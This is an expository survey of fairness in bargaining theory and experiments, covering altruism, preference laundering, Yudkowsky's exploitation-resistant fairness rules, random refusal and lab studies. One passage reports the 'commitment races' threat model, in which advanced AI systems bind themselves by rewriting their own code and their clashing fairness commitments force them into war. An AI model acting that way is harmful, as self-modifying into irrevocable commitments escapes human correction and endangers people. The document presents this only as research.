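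Dworkin argued that if external preferences count, what people get depends on how much others like or respect them. This happens to Nora, who gets less because she likes Paul and he doesn't care about her. The philosopher Jean Hampton gave a similar reason for excluding both malice and affection from an ideal social contract, which would otherwise favour people who are loved and penalise those who are hated.

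Dworkin said that including external preferences is a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving them out is undercounting, since it ignores something people want. Chang agrees that Dworkin, in using that phrase, assumed what he needed to show. If Nora is glad when Paul gets a dollar, two people are pleased, and someone adding up satisfaction has no reason to ignore one of them. But Nora and Paul are deciding who gets the money, and her gladness doesn't obviously give him a stronger claim to it.

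Harsanyi changed his mind about which preferences to exclude. He first excluded only sadism, envy, resentment and malice, arguing that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. By 1988 he agreed with Dworkin that people's special concern for family and friends should be excluded too. He still thought this concern was sincere, and says in his later paper that parents who make sacrifices mainly want their children to be happy, with their own pleasure secondary. That sincerity is a further reason to leave altruism out. If Nora wants Paul to do well for his own sake, his gain isn't a payment to her, and she shouldn't have to accept less money because of it.

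The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of filtering *laundering* preferences. He argued that our reason for counting preferences at all can also be a reason to leave some out. If we count them because everyone matters equally, we can refuse to count a wish that some people should matter less.

The main objection to laundering is that it overrides what people want. If Ben gives Ada's scores three times the weight of his own, both want Thai food, yet a rule that counts only his taste in food would usually select the pizzeria. Chang describes an ascetic who wants to consume less so that others can have more. Dworkin's theory would exclude even that wish, so a planner who followed it would have a reason to make him consume more. In a similar example from the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, an opera singer performs mainly because she likes to please an audience,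 and the theory implies that she should stop.

Laundering also excludes the interests of anyone who is affected by the agreement but has no part in the negotiation. In an experiment reported in *Sharing with the powerless third* (Schwaninger 2022), two people bargained freely and could transfer money to a third person who had no say. The bargainers often gave the third person money while keeping their own payoffs equal. A rule that ignored their concern for others would give the third person nothing. The double-counting argument doesn't apply here, because the third person's interests enter the bargain only through the bargainers' preferences.

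Chang suggests answering the main objection by letting people give up what fairness entitles them to. We would work out Nora's and Ben's shares without counting their altruism, then let them give away as much as they liked. Nora would receive half the money and keep it. Ben could give up his 62 per cent chance of pizza, and both would get the dinner they wanted. This seems the best answer for two people who are free to say no. It does little for the woman who puts herself last, since she would give her share away too.

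### Why bargainers hide their altruism

If the rule counts altruism, Nora does better by concealing it. She gets 0.5 instead of 0.375 if she passes as selfish, and 0.583 if she can convince Paul that she is spiteful, with a weight of −0.2. Bargainers who hide their aversion to risk gain in the same way.

Paul can do the same. If both successfully claim a weight of −0.9, each seems unwilling to accept less than 0.474 of the money, and they divide it evenly. At −1 the even split is the only possible deal, and if either then claims to be any more spiteful, no deal is possible. Bolle and Otto suggest that people do become more spiteful when they bargain, up to the point where the risk of losing the deal outweighs the larger share. Generosity can benefit the generous person when it encourages others to be generous, but a bargainer who lowers her demands invites the other side to raise theirs.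 Anyone who sends a lawyer or a software agent to bargain for her has to decide whether that representative should act on her altruism.

Laundering removes this incentive, because Nora gets half no matter what she says about her feelings for Paul. However, it gives people a reason to disguise spite as a personal taste. A man who wants the house mainly so that his former wife can't have it can say that he loves the garden.

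### Recording altruism and fairness separately

Economists could also keep money and concern for others apart from the start. Capraro (2013), in *A Solution Concept for Games with Altruism and Cooperation*, replaces each player's utility function with three others:

- The *gain function* gives the amount of money, or some other good, that the player wins or loses.
- The *altruism function* gives the amount the player would transfer to the other person in a dictator game, depending on how much each already has and how much the recipient gets for each unit given up.
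- The *fairness function* measures how much the player minds giving up a larger gain for a smaller one.

He calls the result a game in *explicit form*. To divide 100 dollars fairly, we measure how much each player minds getting less than the full 100, then choose the division that makes the total smallest. Suppose how much a player minds is 10 minus the square root of her share. An even split then gives a total of 5.9, the smallest possible, while giving one player everything gives 10.

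Altruism plays no part in this calculation, so a kind person doesn't get less for being kind. But the even split depends on both players seeing money in the same way, as Capraro acknowledges. If one of them is poor and minds every loss twice as much, the same method gives her 80 dollars. *Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (2015) proves a general version in which the players claim shares that add up to the whole sum, and each claims half if they see money in the same way. The method therefore has to compare how much different people mind losing money, a comparison Nash's rule doesn't need. It also explains gifts in the dictator game only because it defines altruism by what people give there.

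### When altruism leaves people worse off

Nora's altruism cost her money, but Paul gained what she lost. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruism can also leave everyone in a family worse off. One reason is that altruists are easy to exploit. Suppose Sam spends all his money because he knows his sister Rosa will help him next year. Rosa might respond by locking her savings in a pension. Sam then has to be more careful, but neither of them can use her savings in a real emergency.

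Bernheim and Stark add that altruists find it hard to punish people who break agreements. In Binmore's prisoner's dilemma, a lone cheater gets 3 and the other player gets nothing, while two cheaters get 1 each. If Rosa's altruism weight is 0.6, letting Sam cheat her is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to her, and cheating him back is worth 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. She won't retaliate, so a selfish Sam can cheat her in every round. Sam then gets 3 per round and Rosa gets nothing, although they could have had 4 between them by cooperating. If Rosa were selfish, her threat to retaliate could have kept them both cooperating.

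Selfish people don't always take advantage of an altruistic relative. Suppose a mother always divides the family's money evenly between herself and her son. If he can give up 10 dollars to earn her 30, the family gains 20 and his share rises by 10, so he does it even if he cares only about himself. This is an example of what economists call the rotten kid theorem. According to *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002), an altruist who acts last gets her best outcome only if selfish people can't change how much it costs her to benefit them. If they can, there may also be another outcome that would be better for everyone. An altruist who acts first can get her best outcome only if, at the margin, each selfish person's actions affect only himself.

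Two altruists can do much better than one. If Rosa and Sam both have a weight of 0.6, each prefers to cooperate whatever the other does, and they get 2 each without any threats. With weights below one half, both would cheat if they played only once, just as selfish people would. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) finds a similar threshold in a model of trade, where a little altruism changes almost nothing and only a high degree of it makes the outcome efficient.

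Hashidate (2026) argues in *Social Preferences and Cooperation* that what people believe about each other's altruism can matter more than how altruistic they are. Suppose a player whose partner cheats her loses 1 instead of getting 0, and both players give the other's payoff a weight of 0.5. If each expects the other to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and cheating 2.5, so both cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat, cheating is worth 1.5 and cooperating only 0.5, so both cheat. Each player will cooperate only if she thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate.

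Hashidate shows that both outcomes can also occur when neither player knows how altruistic the other is, even if they share an accurate idea of how altruistic people are in general. Confidence also matters, because a player who correctly puts the chance of cooperation at three quarters may still cheat if she doubts her estimate and wants to be safe in case it is too high.

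## The view that insisting on fairness is a strategy against exploitation

Nora got more money when Paul believed she was spiteful, because he expected a spiteful person to turn down a small share. She could also have gotten more by convincing him that she refuses small shares on principle. According to a fourth view of fairness, this effect on other people is the reason to insist on a fair share. On this view, Mona should refuse Leo's 20 dollars even if she has nothing against inequality, because proposers make such offers only to people they expect to accept them.

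### The advantage of having fewer options

A bargainer can gain by giving up some of his options, as Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). Suppose a house is worth 20,000 dollars to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay at most 16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he loses 5,000 dollars if he pays more than 16,000. The house would now cost him over 21,000 in total at any higher price, so his claim has become true. A seller who would rather take 16,000 than lose the sale has to accept.

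The bet works only if the seller knows about it and can't persuade the third party to cancel it. The buyer also needs a believable limit. Schelling doubted that anyone could firmly commit to a wage of exactly $2.07½, but a union can commit to the principle that wages rise with the cost of living, even if that principle gives $2.07½. A fairness standard helps in the same way. Mona will find it easier to convince Leo that she won't go below half than that she won't go below 43 dollars.

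Few people arrange bets of this kind, but the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can serve the same purpose. As Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, anger makes people punish a cheat even when calm calculation would lead them not to. Anyone who knows this about Mona has a reason not to cheat her. On this account, she does want to refuse the 20 dollars, as the preference view holds, but people have such feelings because they benefit from having them. This could also explain why, in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, 30 to 40 per cent of responders refused unfair offers even when refusing cost only themselves money.

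Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Promises, Threats and Fairness* presents a model in which people who dislike inequality make more credible promises to behave fairly but less credible threats to punish unfairness. To see how a threat could become less credible, suppose an investor has spent 60 dollars on a joint project worth 100, and her partner offers to give her 60 and keep 40. She ends up 40 dollars behind him if she accepts and 60 behind if she refuses, so her dislike of inequality gives her a reason to accept.

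### Yudkowsky's rule

Refusing everything below a fair share can prevent a deal when people disagree about what is fair. If Mona insists on 50 dollars and Leo honestly thinks she should get 49, both get nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a more flexible policy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His policy lets you accept less than you consider fair, but only if the other side also gets less than it would under the agreement you consider fair.

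His example is a prisoner's dilemma that lasts four rounds. In each round, Tess and Umar get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements. Full cooperation gives them 12 each, and without an agreement they get 8 each. Tess thinks 12 each is fair. Umar thinks this favours her, and that she should get 11 and he should get 13. (The payoffs don't quite allow this, since 11 for Tess leaves at most 12.67 for Umar, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

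| Tess's payoff | Umar's payoff | Can Tess accept? | Can Umar accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | Yes | No |
| 11 | 13 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 14 | No | Yes |

If Tess accepted 11 for herself and 13 for Umar, anyone could get an extra point from her by claiming to share Umar's standard. She can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for Umar, because he would have got 12 by agreeing with her. If he was only pretending to believe in his standard, he lost a point by doing so. Umar can safely accept for the same reason, because Tess gets 10 instead of the 11 he thinks she deserves. Both also get more than the 8 they would each get without an agreement.

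Yudkowsky suggests that each side prepare a list of acceptable agreements, starting with the fair one. The list might begin with 100 each, followed by 98 for yourself and 99 for the other side, then 96 and 98. Each step gives the other side less, so nobody gains by pushing you down your list. Two people with similar standards should find an agreement that is on both lists.

In a comment, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. Tess would get 11 and Umar 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But Umar would get 12 whatever standard he claimed, so even slight ill will towards Tess could lead him to claim that she deserves less. Under Yudkowsky's rule, exaggerating like this would always reduce his own payoff.

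### Refusing at random

The ultimatum game has no intermediate agreements, but Mona can approximate them by refusing at random. *Ultimatum Game*, an article that sets out Yudkowsky's later thinking, recommends that she accept any offer of half or more. If Leo tries to keep *k* dollars out of 100, where *k* is more than 50, she accepts with a probability just under 50/*k*. His average take is then just under *k* × 50/*k* = 50 dollars, so he can't gain by asking for more than half.

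| Leo keeps | Mona accepts with probability just under | Leo's average | Mona's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 (she always accepts) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 5/6 | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 80 | 5/8 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 5/9 | 50 | 5.6 | 44.4 |

If Leo sincerely believes he should keep 60 dollars, Mona gets about 33 on average. She would get nothing if she refused every unequal offer. If she accepted every offer, she would get 40 this time, but proposers who knew this would offer her a dollar.

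In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling had already worked out how large such a threat should be. A threat that always succeeds does no harm, however terrible it is, because nobody has to carry it out. But threats sometimes fail, for example because the other side misunderstands them, so it is best to make the smallest threat that works. Suppose Leo gains 1 by defying a threat that Mona doesn't carry out, and loses *X* if she does. To deter him, she must carry it out with a probability above 1/(1 + *X*). If Leo keeps 60 dollars instead of 50, he gains 10 if she accepts and loses 50 if she refuses. His loss is five times his gain, so *X* is 5 and she must refuse more than one time in six, as in the table.

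How far below 50 dollars Mona should push Leo's average depends on who else he might meet. Suppose Mona accepts an offer of 30 dollars 70 per cent of the time, so Leo averages 49 by making it. This deters him if everyone is like Mona. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts 90 per cent of the time, Leo averages more than 50 from low offers and makes them to everyone, so Mona has to refuse more often to deter him.

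### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* extends Yudkowsky's rule to any number of players. Each player has a *fair set* of all the outcomes in which she doesn't consider herself exploited. The procedure considers only the outcomes in everyone's fair set, and picks one where no player could do better under another of these outcomes without some other player doing worse.

If players could choose any fair sets they liked, there might be no outcome that all of them accepted. So the theory requires that, whatever the others do, each player has some response that keeps the outcome in her fair set. These responses also can't jump when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Under these conditions, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that some outcome is in every player's fair set.

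Suppose two players choose how often to cooperate. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so full cooperation is worth 1 to each. Each player thinks it fair that she cooperates only 90 per cent of the time while the other always does, which would give her 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and the other 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. If she gets less than 1.1, she insists that the other get less than 0.8, by 0.1 for every unit of her own shortfall. If both get *x*, then *x* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *x*), which makes *x* about 0.77. Each player therefore gets about 0.23 less than she would from full cooperation, because both thought it fair to get 0.1 more.

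### Whether it is rational to refuse

If Mona is selfish, her plan to refuse 20 dollars is not subgame perfect, so most game theorists would tell her to accept. *Ultimatum Game* responds with logical decision theory, under which Mona should choose as if her choice also determined what Leo predicted about her. If he offers 20 dollars only to people he expects to accept, people who would refuse seldom get such an offer. The article acknowledges that nobody has formally derived random refusal from this theory.

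One can also concede that refusing is irrational in the single case and still recommend it. An AI agent that blocks any deal giving the other side an unfairly large share, however much it loses by doing so, will do badly against an opponent who has irrevocably committed to demanding everything. If most agents behaved like this, though, nobody would gain by building cleverer or more stubborn bargainers, and everyone would save the effort. This is a good argument for someone designing an agent, who can choose its policy before any offers arrive. But it gives Mona no reason to refuse an offer she already has, unless people she will bargain with later find out what she did.

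### What the strategy requires

Leo has to know Mona's policy or be able to guess it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* points out that players in the usual ultimatum experiment can't communicate and know little about each other, and that random refusal may encourage optimists. If Mona always refused offers of 40 dollars, Leo would have no reason to make one. But if she accepts them 83 per cent of the time and he thinks she accepts 90 per cent, he expects to average 54 dollars and makes the offer. She can discourage him by refusing more often, but then she loses more money on average if he offers 40 anyway.

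Mona also has to see what Leo has taken. That is easy in a laboratory but often hard in the disputes over territory that *Unobserved Offers Bargaining* compares to ultimatum games. If a government can't tell how much a rival has claimed, it can't base its response on the amount.

Finally, the strategy works only if a refusal leaves the proposer worse off. Yudkowsky warns that offering someone a smaller deal does no good if they can get the same offer from someone else. If Leo can take his 60–40 proposal to another responder each time someone refuses, he will eventually keep 60 dollars and lose only time.

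These conditions are easier to meet for people who bargain often and have a reputation, and for companies that can publish the rules their software follows. Strangers who meet only once have little strategic reason to refuse.

### Where the fair point comes from

To use the strategy, Mona must already have a standard for which division is fair. Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of fairness, and his rule works the same way with any definition. Suppose everyone around Mona thinks proposers deserve 90 dollars. If she considers 50 fair and accepts their offers of 10 five times in nine, she averages about 5.60 dollars, while her neighbours get 10. The same policy can protect an even split in one society and a 90–10 split in another. As with inequity aversion, the standard has to come from a principle or a convention.

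When people have different standards of fairness, some of the gains from agreeing are lost even if everyone is honest. The loss can be small if the standards are close. Suppose Emma proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery, which is worth 66.7 to her and 40 to Felix, but Felix thinks Nash's lottery, worth 60 to her and 45 to him, is fair. He can accept her proposal with a probability just under 0.9. Emma then averages about 60 and Felix about 36, so each loses about a tenth of what her proposal was worth to them.

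The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between AI systems, proposes a way to cut such losses that doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. In a *safe Pareto improvement*, the parties make conflict less harmful but commit to bargaining as if it were as harmful as before. For example, Leo and Mona might arrange to get 20 dollars each after a refusal instead of nothing. If he still demands 60 and she still refuses one time in six, both gain about 3 dollars on average. But the commitment has to bind Leo too. Otherwise, a selfish proposer who would have offered half would now demand more, because he could average 53 dollars by demanding 60.

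### When two commitments collide

Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, where a signed offer is binding. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives. If their demands are incompatible, there is no sale, although both wanted one.

*Fairness* can produce the same result. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two advanced AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash solution, and the other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into a war. The result would be milder for Emma and Felix, but still wasteful. If she accepts nothing below 66.7 and he accepts nothing below 45, no lottery satisfies both, so each gets 0.

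The post argues that even intelligent agents may not see this danger and choose better commitments. They have a reason to commit early, before they have thought it through, because whoever commits first can force the other to adapt. The post also argues that an AI system could bind itself more firmly than a person can, by changing its own code. But its author isn't certain that this will be a serious problem.

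Random refusal turns a total breakdown into a partial loss, as with Emma and Felix, and makes committing first less attractive. Suppose Leo meets a responder who has programmed herself to refuse anything below 90 dollars. *Ultimatum Game* advises him to offer 90 at most 55 per cent of the time, so that she gets less than 50 on average. If he always gave in, others would program themselves the same way. The article makes an exception for natural obstacles, since nobody should refuse to harvest a field because its yield is unfair.

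An experiment suggests that people who share a standard of fairness can avoid making incompatible demands. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had 288 students divide 12 euros, with 2 euros for the proposer and nothing for the responder if they failed to agree. In one version, responders could first bind themselves to refuse anything below an amount of their choice. A selfish responder should have chosen 10 euros, but most chose about half of the 12. In another version, both sides bound themselves at the same time. By the end, almost everyone demanded 5 or 6 euros, and agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary ultimatum game. The students all attended one university and apparently all thought of an even split, so the result is weak evidence about people with different standards.

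### People who cannot retaliate

If fairness is only a defence against exploitation, Leo has no reason to be fair to someone who can't refuse, such as the other player in a dictator game. The theory of fair sets has the same gap, since an outcome counts as fair for a player as long as she isn't exploited, even if she is exploiting someone else. Suppose one player's fair set contains every outcome in which she cooperates. The other player can then cooperate as rarely as he likes, and the procedure may select an outcome that gives him 2 and her −1.

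A defender of the strategy can point out that other people may be watching, and they may not want to deal with someone who robs the helpless. People who don't yet know whether they will be strong or weak also have a reason to commit to treating the weak fairly. But these replies don't cover a person who knows that he is strong and that nobody will find out what he does.

It might also be in people's interest to think less strategically. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting* uses a modified ultimatum game to compare Hobbesians, who value their dignity for its practical benefits, with Kantians, who value it for its own sake. It argues that Hobbesians would, under certain conditions, prefer other people to be Kantians, and that someone torn between the two attitudes has strong reasons not to become a Hobbesian. This may give Mona a good reason to care about more than money when Leo insults her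 with a low offer, but it doesn't give Leo a reason to share with someone who has to take whatever he offers.

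## Evidence on whether agreements depend only on preferences

If bargaining solutions such as Nash's describe how people bargain, two pairs of people with the same utilities should make the same deal, whatever they are dividing and whatever deals they are used to. Economists have tested this prediction since the 1970s. Most results have contradicted it, but it is less clear which part of the theory is wrong.

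### Bargaining over chances to win

Early experimenters treated money as utility. Roth and Malouf describe a 1975 experiment in which Nydegger and Owen had 30 pairs of students bargain face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all split it evenly. Ten other pairs also divided a dollar, but one player in each pair could take no more than 60 cents. They split it evenly too, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. Nash's rule gives each player 30 chips, because it ignores differences of scale, but all ten pairs gave 40 chips to the player whose chips were worth one cent and 20 to the other, so that both earned 40 cents.

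A defender of Nash could reply that cents aren't utilities. Roth and Malouf designed the *binary lottery game* to meet this objection. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its owner a 1 per cent chance of winning a prize, which may differ in size between the players. If they can't agree, neither wins anything. Each player ends up with either the prize or nothing, so if nothing has a utility of 0 and the prize a utility of 1, forty tickets have a utility of 0.4, whatever the size of the prize and however cautious the player is. Nash's rule gives each player 50 tickets, whether or not they know each other's prizes.

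Roth and Malouf first ran this game in 1979, with students who sent each other anonymous messages through computer terminals. In one version, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. The eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost evenly. In the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average, while 75 would have given both players the same average winnings. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains that such agreements tended to fall into two clusters, one around equal chances and the other around equal average winnings.

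In a later experiment, 92 students played 184 games in which they divided chips instead of tickets, and they reached agreement in all but seven. When a chip was worth one cent to one player and three cents to the other, and both knew this, nearly all the agreements lay between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money. When players knew only what their own chips were worth, they divided the chips about equally, even in a game where each extra chip for one player meant two fewer for the other. Under Nash's rule, they would have received 75 and 37.5 chips in that game, but the average difference between the two players was less than eight chips.

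However, players did not always insist on equality. In another lottery game, one player could have up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and neither had to give up tickets for the other to get more. Of 19 pairs, 17 agreed on 60 and 30, and only one chose 30 each. This supports Pareto optimality and suggests that few of the players with 30 tickets minded very much that the other had more.

### Money matters more than chips

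A player who knows that the other player's prize is larger can argue for more tickets on that basis. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews a 1981 experiment in which Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan tested whether such arguments explained earlier results. They stated the prizes in chips, whose value in money could differ between the players. Some players knew how many chips the other could win but not what those chips were worth. These players could argue about chips just as other players had argued about money, but they still divided the tickets about equally. When players also knew the money values, the agreements again moved towards equal average winnings.

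Crawford's lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* (2013) summarise these results as a ranking of standards. Players equalise money if they both know enough to do so. Otherwise they equalise lottery tickets, and they equalise chips only if they can do neither. The convention view fits this ranking well, because people have years of experience in dividing money but none in dividing an experimenter's chips.

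The preference view can explain much of it too. *Nash Bargaining*, another set of slides, points out that the prediction of equal tickets assumes that people care only about their own winnings. A player who dislikes having less money than others has a reason to ask for more tickets when she learns that the other player's prize is larger, but not when she learns that the other player could win more chips of unknown value. Her number of tickets then no longer measures the agreement's utility to her. So these experiments show that people don't combine purely selfish preferences with Nash's rule, but the agreements might still depend only on preferences if those include a concern for other people's money.

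### A 20-dollar player and a 5-dollar player

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, examined which player's knowledge of the prizes affected agreements. One player could win 20 dollars and the other 5 dollars. If they split the 100 lottery tickets equally, they would win 10 dollars and 2.50 dollars on average. If the player with the 20-dollar prize got 20 tickets and the other got 80, each would win 4 dollars on average.

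Each player knew their own prize, and the experimenters varied who also knew the other player's prize. In half of the conditions, they told both players who knew both prizes. In the other half, each player knew only that the other might or might not know both prizes.

| Who knew both prizes | Where agreements clustered (20-dollar player's tickets first) | No deal when players knew who had the information | No deal when they did not |
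|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 50–50 | 14% | 8% |
| Only the 20-dollar player | 50–50 | 20% | 17% |
| Only the 5-dollar player | 50–50 and 20–80 | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 50–50 and 20–80 | 17% | 26% |

Players commonly agreed to equal average winnings only when the 5-dollar player knew both prizes. Crawford reports that 20-dollar players who knew both prizes usually refused to reveal their own. Many 5-dollar players suspected the deal was unfair, but most of them settled for 50–50. He argues that people who were simply trying to be fair would not have hidden their prizes, and that the players used fairness standards mainly to coordinate and avoid ending up with nothing.

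Inequity aversion could also explain the silence. For the 20-dollar player, giving up a ticket costs 20 cents on average, gives the other player 5 cents and narrows the gap by 25 cents. If we apply Fehr and Schmidt's formula to average winnings, this is worthwhile only if β is above 0.8. The 5-dollar player would refuse an even split of the tickets if she knew both prizes and her α were above 1/3. The formula therefore predicts that her knowledge will matter more than his. But people differ in how much they dislike inequality, so from this dislike alone we would expect agreements to be spread out between 50–50 and 20–80. The two separate clusters are easier to explain if players had two fairness standards in mind.

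The disagreements also count against the theories of Nash and Rubinstein, in which players who know each other's utilities always reach a deal. Disagreements were most common when only the 5-dollar player knew both prizes and neither player knew what the other had been told. The 20-dollar player might then doubt that the other prize was so small, and the 5-dollar player couldn't tell whether any expressed doubt was genuine or a bargaining tactic.

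On the strategy view, players insist on a fair share because doing so increases their payoff. In the conditions where players didn't know who had the information, 5-dollar players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached a deal. But they also reached fewer deals, and Roth reports that their average payoff was about the same as that of players who knew less, so insisting on a larger share made little difference to what they earned overall. Opponents were anonymous and changed after every game, so players couldn't build the reputation that this strategy usually requires.

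### Training people to expect a split

If expectations help determine the agreement, changing them should change the agreement even when the prizes stay the same. Roth and Schoumaker tested this with 30 students, half of whom could win $40 and half $10. Everyone knew both prizes. In each game, both players first demanded a number of tickets. If their demands totaled more than 100, each player could either repeat their demand or accept what the other had offered. If both repeated their demands, neither won anything.

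Twenty of the students unknowingly played the first 15 games against a computer. In one group, the computer always held out for at least 75 tickets against the 40-dollar players and gave in to demands of up to 80 from the 10-dollar players. In another, its play led both kinds of player to expect about half of the tickets. A third group played against one another from the start. In the last ten games, all the students played against people from their own group, and each could see how the other had done in games 11 to 15.

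| Group | 40-dollar player's tickets when they agreed | 10-dollar player's tickets when they agreed | Games without a deal, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained towards 20–80 | 27.3 | 69.5 | 9 |
| No training | 43.2 | 55.7 | 15 |
| Trained towards 50–50 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 9 |

The differences between the groups did not shrink over the ten games. Players expected a certain split, met others who expected it too, and so had no reason to change. The trained groups also had fewer disagreements, but that difference could have been due to chance.

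Suppose a 40-dollar player demands 50 tickets and a 10-dollar player demands 80. The 40-dollar player gets 20 tickets if he gives in, so he should hold out unless he thinks there is more than a 60 per cent chance that the other player will hold out too. The 10-dollar player gets 50 tickets if she gives in, so her limit is 37.5 per cent. In Harsanyi's account of Nash's theory, the player with the lower limit gives in, which here is the 10-dollar player. In the group trained towards 20–80, however, the 40-dollar players usually gave in, because they had learned to expect that the other side would not.

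This is better evidence for the convention view than the earlier experiments provide, because all three groups had the same prizes and the same information about them. It is unlikely that students in one group disliked inequality much more than those in another just by chance. But each group had only ten people and played only ten games after its training. The experiment also relied on misleading the students about whom they were playing.

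### Which conventions last

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, ran a similar experiment with 252 students in groups of 12. Each student played 50 games, sometimes as player I and sometimes as player II. In every game, both players demanded lottery tickets, and the possible agreements gave player I up to 10 tickets and player II up to 5. During the first ten games, computer opponents trained each group towards one of four bargaining solutions. The students then played one another.

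| Solution used in training | Tickets for players I and II | Typical demands at the end, by group |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 and 4.1 | 6.4 to 7.2 for player I, 3.4 to 3.6 for player II |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 and 3.4 | 7.2 to 8.2 for player I, 3.0 to 3.3 for player II |
| Nash | 8.4 and 2.9 | 8.0 to 8.6 for player I, 2.9 to 3.1 for player II |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 and 2.1 | About 1.5 tickets away from where training aimed |

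All the groups began close to the solution they had been trained towards, but those trained on the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions soon moved away. They moved because Binmore and colleagues had changed the rules so that the computer sometimes accepted demands that slightly exceeded what was available. At the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, this meant a player could gain a little, on average, by changing his demand. The only demands that neither player could improve on lay in a region that included the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, and all the groups ended up in or near it.

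The students would have been better off staying at the utilitarian solution. Each played both roles about equally often, so they would have averaged 6 tickets a game there, compared with 5.65 at the Nash solution and 4.1 at the egalitarian one. They left it anyway, because each could do slightly better in the game at hand. This counts against the view that an attractive principle is enough to keep people at an agreement. It also limits the convention view, since a group could start from any of the four solutions but stay at only some of them.

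After the last game, the students said what they thought was a fair amount for each player. The typical answer in each group was close to what its members had been demanding at the end. Even groups trained to divide the tickets equally now called it fair for player I to get between about 5.6 and 7.1 tickets and player II between 3.4 and 3.7. This fits Binmore's theory that fairness norms come to follow bargaining power.

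Individual answers varied much more. A student's own last demand explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in what students called fair. Some may have used "fair" to mean only that an outcome was normal for this game. About 35 per cent said people ought to play fair in such a situation, and the rest thought it acceptable to use their bargaining power. Binmore and colleagues also admit that aids on the students' screens made it easy to see which demand would have done best against the others' most recent ones, which may have encouraged students to look for small gains. But five groups without the most direct of these aids behaved in much the same way.

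### When the same numbers mean different things

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. Unlike the players in the experiments above, these respondents had nothing at stake. Most were young applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

In one version, Jones and Smith care only about how much of a certain vitamin they get. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either fruit. If Jones takes 8 grapefruit and Smith takes everything else, each gets 800 milligrams. If Jones takes all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados, the total is larger, but Jones gets 1,200 and Smith 600.

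In another version, the same numbers describe tastes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents for either. In a third, Jones and Smith differ only in their beliefs about how much of the vitamin the fruits contain. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also lowered Smith's 50 to make him worse at absorbing the vitamin, or less keen on fruit.

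| What the numbers describe | Smith's number | People asked | Chose equal vitamins or value | Chose the largest total | Chose half of each fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% | 8% |
| Needs | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% | 4% |
| Needs | 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 12% | 17% |
| Tastes | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% | 9% |
| Tastes | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% | 12% |
| Beliefs | 50 | 145 | 51% | 7% | 34% |

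The remaining answers gave Jones other numbers of grapefruit and Smith everything else. When Smith needed more fruit to get the same benefit, most people gave him more, even if that left Jones with considerably less. Fewer did so when Smith absorbed the vitamin so poorly that equal benefits would have left Jones with only 2 grapefruit. When Smith merely liked fruit less, few people gave him extra to make up for it, and almost half gave Jones all the grapefruit.

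These results are compatible with the view that fairness follows from general principles, but not if those principles use only utilities. The vitamin version measures both men's benefits in milligrams, which allows a comparison between people that preferences alone do not. The rule that equalises their benefits matches most answers about needs but fits answers about tastes poorly. A successful principle would therefore also have to depend on where the benefits come from. In a later study of such questions, *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, Bar-Hillel (1992) notes that real problems seldom come labelled as "needs" or "tastes", which makes it hard to predict what people will call just.

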